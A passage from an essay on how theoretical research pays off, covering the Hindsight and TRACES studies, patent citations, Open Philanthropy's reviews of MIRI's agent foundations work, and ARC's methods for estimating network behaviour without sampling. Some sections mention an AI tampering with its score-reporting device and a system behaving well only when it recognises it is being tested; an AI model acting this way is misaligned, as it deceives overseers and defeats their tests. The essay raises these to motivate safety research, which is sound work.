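| Share from research without a practical aim | 0.3% | About 70% |

The look-back period probably explains more of the difference than anything else. If undirected research is busiest 20 to 30 years before an innovation, much of the research that mattered to a weapon of 1960 was done before 1940, and the Hindsight teams hardly looked that far back. Missile engineers use Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations all the time, but neither could be counted. The teams could trace fewer than 16 per cent of the technological events to science done after 1935. The rest came from nineteenth-century theory, from trial and error, or from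 inventions that needed no scientific explanation.

The studies also stopped at different points. The TRACES researchers ended each history at the innovation, whereas the military teams included problems that engineers solved while building the weapon. For the Minuteman II missile, about 60 per cent of the events happened after development had started, when work is rarely motivated by curiosity.

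Two of the five innovations in TRACES, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are tools for doing science, so it isn't surprising that scientists did much of the work behind them. The military teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out any knowledge that both had used. They also gave every event equal weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better steel for a howitzer. They argued that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large and heavy. That's true, but funders also want to know which contributions would have been hardest to replace.

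Both sponsors got answers that suited them. The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its own research spending had paid off, and the teams found that the department had directly funded 85 per cent of the events. The National Science Foundation had an interest in showing that basic research leads to useful things. The choice of what to trace and how far back to go was enough to produce very different results without anyone falsifying anything.

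Scientists attacked the military study as soon as its early results appeared. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item from the American Institute of Physics, reported that some federal officials thought the study had no direct relevance to the usefulness of basic research in general. The preface to the final report acknowledged that the study "did not examine the role of basic science".

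### Undirected research is not the same as theory

Neither percentage measures the success of theory-first programmes. The Hindsight report lists information theory and filter theory together as one of four groups of scientific work that a particularly large number of weapons relied on. Most of this work was not tied to a specific weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers faced. The whole study included only about two undirected events, so nearly all of this work must have counted as directed. Diffie's work on signatures and Hoare's on program proofs would probably have counted as directed too, because both men had a use in mind. The 0.3 per cent therefore counts against research with no use in view, over a few decades, but not against years of theorems aimed at a practical problem.

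Even for undirected research, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much was done, and the Department of Defense sponsored relatively little. If undirected research had received 0.3 per cent of the money, it would have produced events at the same rate per dollar as everything else. The 70 per cent figure has the same problem, because nobody counted the non-mission research that led to nothing.

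The military teams also examined a sample of important contributions from people who were not recognised experts at the time. Fairly consistently, other researchers knew about the work but disagreed about its merit, and the person who turned out to be right left the group and found money elsewhere. The report recommended that every field have several independent sources of funding. That seems sensible, and it fits the experience of Merkle, whose project one teacher turned down before another encouraged it. But the teams examined only dissenters whose ideas ended up in weapons. Many others may have left their groups, found new money and produced nothing, so rejection by one's peers is not by itself a sign of promise.

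### Following citations from papers to patents

*The Dual Frontier*, published in 2017 by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, used citations to connect 4.8 million American patents with 32 million research papers. Its count therefore didn't depend on experts deciding which events mattered. If a patent cites a paper, that paper is one link from a patent. If no patent cites a paper, but a one-link paper does, it is two links away, and so on. The same measure works in the other direction, from a patent back to the nearest paper.

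Of the papers cited at least once, 80 per cent connected to a later patent, and 61 per cent of patents connected back to an earlier paper. Most of these connections were two to four citations long. Jones told Kellogg Insight, the school's magazine, that the network suggested a "much more widespread interaction between inventions and science than I expected".

A patent that cited a paper directly came roughly seven years after it on average, and longer chains of citations generally took longer. Fields differed widely, with computer science among the closest to patents and mathematics among the farthest. A mathematical theory therefore tends to reach inventors through several layers of other people's research, which delays its influence and makes it harder for a funder to see.

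The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because chains of citations spread quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patent cites five papers and every paper cites 30 others, with no overlap. Five papers are then one link away from the patent, 150 are two links away, 4,500 are three and 135,000 are four. Not all 135,000 can reasonably be credited with the invention. The 80 per cent figure also leaves out uncited papers, which presumably include many of the failures.

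Above all, a citation doesn't show that the invention depended on the theory. Patents cite earlier work mainly to establish what is legally new, not to record where the inventor got the idea. David MacKay rediscovered codes like Gallager's without relying on Gallager's thesis, so a later patent that cited the thesis would show that Gallager was first but not whose work led to the invention. A citation can also suggest the wrong order of events. The American medical match had been running for ten years when Gale and Shapley published their theory, but software for a modern match might well cite them.

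Missing links are equally hard to interpret. Nobody outside GCHQ could cite its secret papers on encryption, and a government can use auction theory to sell spectrum without anyone filing a patent.

*Standing on the shoulders of science* (Krieger 2024) later used Ahmadpoor and Jones's measure to estimate a "science premium", the extra private value of patents that are closer to science. Earlier work by Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer, described in Clancy's *How useful is science*, had found that patents tended to be more valuable the shorter the chain of citations between them and a scientific paper. There were reasons to expect no premium, since competitors can read the same papers, which should wear away any advantage, and many people in the technology industry think the most valuable inventions come from engineers and users.

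This is decent evidence that companies benefit from working near the research frontier. It is weaker evidence that the research made the patents valuable, since companies with the best engineers may also read the most papers. A funder also can't use it to decide whether to back a new theory, because the average patent value leaves out theories that never reached a patent.

### From a sign of promise to a probability

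To estimate a new theory's chances, a researcher would have to start with every previous attempt, as Bernstein did when he counted how many cipher proposals had failed. Nobody has done this for theory-first programmes in general, so a funder has to start with a guess. The numbers in the following example are invented.

If 50 of 1,000 programmes will succeed, a funder who knows nothing else about them should give each one a 5 per cent chance. Some sign of promise, such as a striking early theorem, might appear in 80 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures. Forty of the 50 successes would then have it, but so would 190 of the 950 failures. A programme with the sign would therefore have 40 chances in 230 of succeeding, or about 17 per cent.

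Suppose a second sign, perhaps a toy demonstration, is equally informative and independent of the first among both successes and failures. Then 32 of the 40 remaining successes have it, as do 38 of the 190 remaining failures, and the chance of success rises to 32 in 70, or about 46 per cent. The calculation is quicker with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. They start at 1 to 19, and each sign multiplies them by 4, giving 4 to 19 after the first and 16 to 19 after the second.

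Signs of promise are seldom independent, though. A talented founder is likely to produce both a good theorem and a good demonstration, even if the programme eventually fails. Suppose that, among programmes with a theorem, 36 of the 40 successes and 95 of the 190 failures also have a demonstration. Each sign on its own can still be four times as likely in a success as in a failure, but together they raise the chance of success only to 36 in 131, or about 27 per cent. If the two always appeared together, the second would add nothing and the chance would stay at 17 per cent. Catastrophe theory's eminent founder, difficult theorem and many enthusiastic followers were probably not three independent pieces of evidence.

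Forgotten failures distort the estimate even more. If another 190 of the 950 failures also had a striking theorem that historians never recorded, a theorem is only twice as likely in a success as in a failure, and a programme with one has a 40 in 420 chance of success, or less than 10 per cent. If the records also miss half the failures that had demonstrations, a theorem and a demonstration together, as independent signs, give a 17 per cent chance, which is what the funder thought one sign gave.

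| What the funder knows | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the base rate | 5% |
| One sign, four times likelier in successes | 17% |
| Two independent signs | 46% |
| Two correlated signs, as above | 27% |
| Two independent signs, with half the failures that had each sign unrecorded | 17% |

A 17 per cent chance of success may still be enough to justify funding. If success would be worth a hundred times the cost, even the original 5 per cent is enough. The calculation is more useful for catching a funder who has become nearly certain after three or four encouraging signs, because that certainty is justified only if the signs are independent of each other and rare among failures.

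### Working to a deadline

A funder with a fixed deadline needs to know how likely a programme is to succeed in time. The Hindsight report put the lag for directed basic research at about nine years from the idea to its use in developing a weapon. Some undirected work took 20 years or more. These figures are probably too low, because the teams could count only results that had already reached a weapon. They finished collecting data in 1967, so an idea from 1955 that needed 25 years couldn't have appeared in the study.

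Public-key cryptography took about twenty years to reach ordinary users, and formal verification took forty to reach a practical kernel. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in five eventual successes arrives within ten years. A programme with a 17 per cent chance of ever succeeding then has about a 3 per cent chance of doing so within a decade, and one with a 46 per cent chance has about 9 per cent. Stronger signs of promise raise the ten-year chance only in proportion to the chance of eventual success, so a programme can be well worth funding for the long term and still be unlikely to help somebody who needs an answer in ten years.

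The builders of the Polaris A-1, a submarine-launched missile, had a tight schedule, so they avoided new technology where they could. They settled the main technical guidelines in 1957 and had the missile in service in 1960. It used surprisingly little new technology, and its launching system relied mainly on torpedo technology from before 1945. Developers of three other systems started work after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the Hindsight teams found that it didn't. Designers had extrapolated from experience, and had to extrapolate further for more advanced weapons. For the same reason, a programme's own forecast of when it will be ready deserves some suspicion.

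A deadline matters less for early theoretical work, which is usually cheap. In the military study, the median scientific event that the department funded cost about $60,000 and the median technological one about $45,000, in dollars of the time. Taking a typical event from first demonstration to readiness for use cost about another fifteen times that amount. A funder can therefore pay for a few years of theory, as Bell Labs did with Shannon, and reassess before committing to the expensive stage.

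The funder should also ask what an unfinished programme would leave behind. Shannon's theorem gave engineers a usable limit decades before they had good codes, whereas the first thirty years of work on fully homomorphic encryption produced only partial schemes. Alignment researchers may have only a few years before the systems that worry them arrive, so an early limit or a reliable test could be more useful to them than a complete theory that comes too late.

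Some kinds of work may now reach use faster than historical lags suggest. AI agents have already made it much quicker to verify a kernel, and similar time savings are plausible wherever what remains is mostly proof or programming that a computer can check. Such savings are less certain when researchers still lack the right definition or are waiting for hardware, as with quantum computing.

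## Expert review of an alignment theory: agent foundations

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had to decide how much to spend on agent foundations, a theory-first alignment agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). With no base rate to go on, it asked twelve experts to judge MIRI's recent work on the agenda. Most were unimpressed, as MIRI had predicted, but Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000. A year later it gave much more, largely because one further expert was enthusiastic.

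### The case for starting with ideal reasoning

MIRI worried that developers would build very capable AI systems by trial and error without knowing why they worked. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, then the institute's executive director, gives a small example. In 2002 two researchers used a search program modelled on evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It passed the test but would have failed in a room without a computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the simulation left out radio signals.

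Soares chose research problems by asking what people still couldn't solve if the task were far easier. For example, even with a computer the size of Jupiter and the single goal of making as much diamond as possible, they couldn't write the program. With unlimited computing power, they would know how to maximise a score that arrives from outside, by treating every possible program as a hypothesis about where the score comes from. But this method doesn't examine the inner workings of those hypotheses, so it provides no way to identify which parts represent carbon atoms. If a system using this method could reach the device that reports the score, it would probably score highest by tampering with the device.

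Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* sets out an agenda that includes four problems about reliable reasoning. How can a reasoner model a world that contains the reasoner? How should it make decisions? How confident should it be about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out? And how can it trust a successor more capable than itself?

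Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended this kind of work with a fable, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). In a world with simple rockets but no calculus or Newton's laws, a researcher who wants to reach the moon is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the earth for ever. Her visitor can't see the connection. Nobody plans to travel by cannonball, but people who can't solve this problem don't understand motion in space well enough to aim a rocket.

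The fable is persuasive partly because readers know that Newton's laws exist. Nobody knew whether intelligence had laws as simple or as useful. Soares had offered real precedents, including Turing's theory of computation, Kolmogorov's foundations for probability, and Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, 46 years before a machine beat the world champion. All of these are successes, so they don't show how often theory-first work succeeds.

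### Logical induction

The agenda's best-known result is about how confident to be in mathematical statements that haven't been proved. Ordinary probability theory sets an impossible standard for this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because in logic anything implies a true mathematical statement. So anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain about the digit, even without having calculated it.

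*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a weaker standard based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow program proves theorems one after another, gradually settling what some of the shares are worth.

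Suppose the reasoner gives a 50 per cent probability to "this digit is a 7" for every late digit of π. A trader can sell one share on each digit for 50 cents and pay out $1 on about one digit in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents a share. If the digits are otherwise unpredictable, the reasoner can stop these losses only by moving its prices towards 10 cents. Or suppose it charges 70 cents for "this program outputs 0" and 60 cents for "this program outputs 1". A trader who sells both collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1, because the program can't do both.

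A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it by making unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if a computer can work out each day's trades in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Each day, the trader's holdings are valued in every way that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but eventually rise above any ceiling.

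Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm works through a list of all the efficient traders, admitting more of them as time passes. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could lose more than that. It then adds the orders together, giving less weight to traders further down the list, and searches for prices at which the combined order can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because traders are not allowed to change their orders abruptly when prices change slightly. If any one trader could make unlimited gains, so could the combined order, which these prices prevent.

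The same rule about jumps deals with statements about the market itself, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". A share in that statement is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so every price seems to be wrong. But the market's prices settle so close to 50 cents that no permitted trader can keep profiting forever.

Several other good properties follow from this one requirement. The probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. The market learns patterns among provable statements, often long before the theorem-prover reaches them, and it also learns what its own probabilities are. As with Vickrey's auction, a simple condition had consequences that people had wanted for separate reasons, some of them since the 1950s.

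Nobody can use the algorithm, though, and Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way of selecting which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply only eventually, with poor limits on how long that might take. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so the definition allows a million years of absurd prices. The theory also has no equivalent of channel capacity to show how well a reasoner could do in an hour.

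### What the reviewers found

The review took place just before this result appeared in print. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, favouring work by newer staff, as the funder had asked. Two of the funder's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers. The funder also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was confidential and not yet written up, so only Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy officer, reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the agenda should make AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

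The advisers concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. Reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers compared MIRI's total output with what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and they thought a supervised student would have done substantially better.

The exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about HOL, a logic used in proof checkers. They built a system for reasoning about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, and so on to any chosen depth. By Gödel's theorem, a logic of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so each extra layer needs a slightly stronger assumption. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people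 in the world could have started such a project immediately. But the reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried the method on a program that updates itself, the use they had developed it for.

The advisers were more doubtful about relevance. Most expected advanced AI systems to reason by learned rules of thumb rather than by proving theorems. One of them, reviewing a paper called "Inductive Coherence", objected that a guarantee about what a system will eventually believe is of little use for a system that thinks for a while and then acts. A system could meet the guarantee and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which changed a popular training method so that AI systems were less prone to overestimate their future rewards. Soares replied that other researchers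 would do that kind of work anyway, so MIRI could add more by studying what they neglected.

The strong consensus among the advisers was that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall verdict on relevance "particularly tentative". Some advisers thought a version of the agenda could be valuable if pursued well.

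The funder therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000 for one year because it doubted its own judgement. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. MIRI had also been writing about how to give AI systems the right goals since 2001, when hardly anyone else was, and had brought other useful people into the field. A smaller part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

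Open Philanthropy was deciding whether the research was worth pursuing, not whether to accept the theory, and several of its reasons had nothing to do with the theorems. The grant is therefore poor evidence that experts found the theory promising.

### A bad review that MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, MIRI warned that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. Soares quantified this prediction and later published the numbers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

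| Result | Soares's forecast chance of a "good" outside review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (unfinished draft) | 25% | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | Sound, but not very interesting |
| Asymptotic convergence | 8% | Added little, with gaps in the proof |
| Logical induction | No forecast | No outside review |

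A lukewarm review seems to have been slightly less likely after real progress than after none, so it gave the funder weak evidence against progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paper has an 80 per cent chance of a lukewarm review if the progress is real and a 95 per cent chance if it isn't. A funder who started at 50 per cent should drop only to 46 per cent after a lukewarm review, but rise to 80 per cent after a good one. The review could therefore help MIRI far more than hurt it. The HOL paper did get a good review despite the odds, though mainly for technical skill rather than relevance to AI.

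MIRI's accurate forecast isn't evidence of progress either, since people who had achieved nothing could have forecast lukewarm reviews just as well.

The reviewers' reasons were more useful than their ratings because other people could check the reasons. Soares accepted many of these reviewers' criticisms, whereas Merkle's referee had relied on an assumption that Merkle's paper showed to be unnecessary. One reviewer found gaps in the main proof of the asymptotic convergence paper. Soares had expected no serious technical objections, but he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor then supplied the missing steps.

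The reviewers missed something by judging the papers separately. One method made probabilities respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two incompatible claims never added up to more than 100 per cent. The other made probabilities follow observed frequencies, such as how often a 7 appears among the digits of π. The obvious ways of doing each interfered with the other, and the attempt to reconcile them led to logical induction. MIRI (2016) cited this as a reason to be more confident in the earlier papers than the reviewers were. But one sceptical adviser, an outsider writing a short review, had noticed the conflict between the two methods, called it perhaps more interesting than the paper under review, and could imagine it proving fruitful.

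Lack of time also doesn't explain why Dewey was unconvinced. He had worked with MIRI before and had a background in alignment research. Soares was surprised that they still disagreed so much, and admitted that he had answered Dewey's questions badly until late in the process. If a sympathetic specialist can't follow the argument after 100 hours, either the argument is weak or its supporters explain it poorly. A funder may not be able to tell which, but both make AI developers less likely to use the theory.

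### Who the advisers were

Some people who read about the review objected that all four advisers either came from machine learning or favoured alignment research based on it. When the grant was announced, Dario Amodei was at OpenAI, Christopher Olah at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. All four had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about problems that researchers could study in machine learning systems. When Open Philanthropy later made a grant to OpenAI, it didn't appear to have consulted a similar panel inclined to be sceptical of the machine learning approach.

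The usual reply is that Christiano started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning, and that hardly anyone outside the institute knew its work better. He was also the adviser who liked it most, so knowing the work did seem to matter. The critics answered that the funder could have asked a dozen or so other contributors to an online forum for agent foundations. Several of them later joined MIRI, so they would probably have been biased in the other direction, but including one or two on the panel would have made it harder to dismiss the result as a difference in taste.

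As machine learning researchers, the advisers may have undervalued an unfamiliar style of mathematics. But they were a sensible group to ask about the agenda's relevance, which depended heavily on what kind of AI was coming. They also had recent evidence, since DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used deep learning, had beaten a champion Go player earlier that year.

### One enthusiastic reader and $3.75 million

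In 2017 Dewey published his own longer assessment. He thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if hardly anyone did other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after allowing for the alternatives, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. He had found no case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. AIXI, a well-known formula for an ideal agent, had inspired some researchers, but that was a much weaker benefit than MIRI was hoping for.

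Dewey also expected a very promising theory to have won over more AI researchers. He saw a problem with this argument, because he thought MIRI's decision theory work was good philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that probability theory was a better comparison. Engineers don't build perfect Bayesian reasoners, but they use probability theory to understand the systems they do build. A theory of logical uncertainty might be useful in the same way.

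Even at 10 per cent, Dewey wanted somebody to continue the work, because few other funders would pay for it and it might prove important. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

That October, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), the main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Although its advisers were still sceptical on balance, Open Philanthropy had a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It was also less worried about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had made other grants in the field by then.

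The new grant, $1.25 million a year, was close to the amount the funder had declined to give in 2016. In *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), MIRI presented the change as a response to its technical work.

The more experts read a paper, the less one enthusiastic reader should count. Suppose each expert has a 10 per cent chance of loving a theory that leads nowhere. If ten experts read it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will love it. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited, but it didn't say how many people it had asked.

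A philosopher of science complained that Open Philanthropy had given only a few paragraphs of explanation for a grant more than seven times the size of the first. When she asked for the reviewer's reasoning, Open Philanthropy said it didn't have permission to share it. She thought the funder should have used a panel, looked at the applicants' publication record and set milestones for further payments. She also pointed out that *Logical Induction* had not appeared in a journal. By then, however, a short version had appeared in conference proceedings as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017).

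Defenders of the grant answered that panels tend to choose what is easy to justify, whereas Open Philanthropy wanted to back unpopular ideas that might prove very important. This is a fair argument for letting one person make a bold decision, but not for keeping the reasons secret. If the review had been published anonymously, other researchers could have checked its arguments, as they could in 2016, and an enthusiastic review that nobody else can read is much less useful to the next funder.

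In 2019 Open Philanthropy added about $2.65 million over two years. This time the combined judgements of a committee determined the amount.

### MIRI's change of course

The research became even harder to judge from outside. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results private by default, partly because it feared helping people build dangerous AI. Shlegeris, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, described working on this "nondisclosed-by-default" research, which combined mathematics with programming. Secrecy denied outsiders the chance to find mistakes in the work, as it had with GCHQ's cryptography. At the end of 2020 MIRI said that the newer line of research had largely failed.

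A colleague later reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought their past alignment research had failed and that no new direction they knew of was promising enough for them to pursue. In January 2024 MIRI prioritized policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without government action to stop the most advanced AI development. Its agent foundations researchers left that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for an international halt.

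People elsewhere have continued the theory on a small scale. Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the unfinished draft that divided reviewers in 2016, later developed a mathematical theory of agents based on learning. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where researchers look for ways to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) builds on logical induction and calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. This praise comes from specialists who were already interested in the problem, but it suggests that the 2016 verdict on MIRI's progress was too harsh, or at least too early.

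The advisers' verdict on relevance seems to have held up better. Ten of the 20 years they considered have passed, and the most capable AI systems are deep neural networks, including the ones that broke HAWK and proved the xv6 kernel correct. Whether or not such systems already count as transformative, the case in which the advisers expected the agenda to help least is now much more likely than it seemed in 2016. No developer is known to have used logical induction to make such a system safer.

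Some mathematicians think it is too soon to give up on agent foundations. Their research is cheap, it needs different skills from work on neural networks, and progress in AI might slow down. If governments imposed the halt that MIRI wants, theorists would also have more time. These are decent reasons to pay a few people to continue, but they depend on delays that may not happen.

In 2016, Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two questions. He was more optimistic than they were that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first, and so far the advisers have been right about that. He was also more pessimistic about making powerful AI systems safe without a principled understanding of how they reason. Nobody has settled that question, and the success of deep learning has made it more urgent.

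## A theorem and a measurable test: predicting network behaviour without sampling

Researchers at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) also want a principled way to predict what powerful AI systems will do. Unlike agent foundations, their agenda can be compared with an existing method, which is to estimate a neural network's average behaviour by running it on many random inputs. ARC conjectures that a calculation from the network's weights can always do at least as well, and in May 2026 its researchers proved this for a simple class of untrained networks.

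### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a developer wants to be 95 per cent confident that an AI system will cause a catastrophe on fewer than one input in a billion. The developer would need about three billion random runs without a catastrophe. Even that wouldn't help if the system could recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an alternative. A hypothetical program would read each of the system's responses and output 1 if it was catastrophic and 0 otherwise, so its average output would be the probability of a catastrophic response. If researchers could calculate that average from the system's weights, they could train the system to reduce it without having seen a failure.

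To see how structure could help, suppose the program outputs 1, meaning a catastrophe, exactly when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the system's design makes them independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see a single case, but only about three million to estimate the probability of each condition separately. In a real network, it is hard to find such structure and to know that it can be relied on.

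### From heuristic arguments to a benchmark

In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu started from the observation that mathematicians often assume two things are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. For example, about one number in 14 near one million is prime. If n and n + 2 were unrelated, both would be prime about one time in 190. But when n is odd, so is n + 2, which raises the estimate to one in 95. A similar correction for multiples of three lowers it to one in 127. Further corrections give about one in 145, which agrees well with actual counts, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. ARC wanted an algorithm that could estimate a neural network's behaviour in the same way, revising a crude estimate as it received more information about the network's structure.

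Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early statement of the plan, listed three challenges: defining such arguments, finding good ones for a model's behaviour, and checking whether a particular output happened for the reason an argument gives. It forecast significant progress within six months and named the second challenge as the main technical risk. ARC usually rejected an algorithm as soon as anyone could think of a plausible way it might fail. *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research* acknowledges that this method lets ARC consider many ideas quickly but may miss methods that exploit features of realistic networks. The method also left ARC with no way to tell when an estimate was good enough.

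The matching sampling principle, which ARC published in 2025, supplied a benchmark. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an average whose expected squared error is ε² times the variance of the network's output. The principle conjectures that for any kind of network there is an estimator with

time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time for one run

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it works out the answer from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It may use an explanation of the network that is about as long as the list of weights. Since the explanation could simply contain the answer to a single question, the full version of the principle requires estimates that are good on average across a family of questions. In another version, a second algorithm has to produce the explanation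 from the training process as it runs, in time proportional to the training time. If it took as long as the training itself, the total computation would double.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition, but ARC illustrates the idea with a network that has 2ⁿ possible inputs and a crude argument that its average output is 0. An estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, unless its explanation of the network gives a reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. This seems unreasonable for an ordinary program, but makes more sense for an AI system that may be behaving well because it has noticed it is being tested.

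Sampling is only a baseline, so unlike Shannon's capacity it doesn't show how much improvement is possible. But a method that matched it everywhere would be remarkable. For example, it could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### Carrying a distribution through a network

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer takes n numbers, multiplies them by an n × n table of weights, and applies an activation function to each result. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, as they are before training, with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The inputs are drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance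 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all inputs, given one such network's weights.

A small example shows why this is hard to do exactly. When two independent inputs pass through ReLU, each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. A neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other, which gives a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.682, and then applies ReLU again. The final average is 0.282. It would be 0.329 if the difference were normally distributed, but it isn't; for example, the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time.

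If the neuron instead added 128 such results and subtracted another 128, the same shortcut would be wrong by only about 0.04 per cent, because a sum of many independent numbers is nearly normally distributed. The method therefore works best on wide networks.

Neurons in later layers share inputs, so they aren't independent, and the calculation uses cumulants to track how they vary together. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe how the joint distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. In the tiny example, the third-order term is zero because the difference is symmetric, and including the fourth-order term improves the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313.

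Wu and colleagues choose a maximum order K and start with the cumulants of the inputs, which they know exactly. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a simple way. They expand the activation function as a series of polynomials and drop the terms that should be small. They repeat this layer by layer and read the answer from the means at the end, without running the network on any input.

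Higher orders are more accurate but require more computation. With 256 neurons there are 65,536 second-order cumulants, nearly 17 million third-order ones and over four billion fourth-order ones, before removing duplicates. For the third order and above, Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the largest table, which makes the calculation about n times faster.

They also found that some terms involving the same neuron more than once don't shrink as the network gets wider, so they added two corrections for these terms. When they removed the corrections in an experiment, the error stopped falling with width, as their analysis had predicted. So the theory helped them design the algorithm as well as prove things about it.

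### The theorem and the experiment

Each run of a network n neurons wide takes about n² steps per layer, so sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to achieve a squared error of order ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their method achieves the same error in time of order n/ε². For a network 1,000 neurons wide, that is a thousand times faster, apart from constant factors that the theorem does not specify.

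The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows and that the activation functions are polynomials. This excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect to be able to extend the proof. The squared error ε² must be at most of order 1/n² but may not shrink faster than every power of 1/n. For looser error targets, they proved only that their method matches sampling. The guarantee covers the average over random networks, not every individual network.

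A theorem about very wide networks doesn't establish whether 256 neurons is wide enough, so the researchers tested the method on ReLU networks of realistic size. They used the average of about 17 billion runs of each network as the correct answer. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions of the method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, sometimes matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces the inputs more evenly, was only one to ten times better than ordinary sampling.

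The advantage depended on depth. It was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight the method began to do worse than sampling when it used fourth-order cumulants. The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes most of the running time, but Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

### Rare events and training

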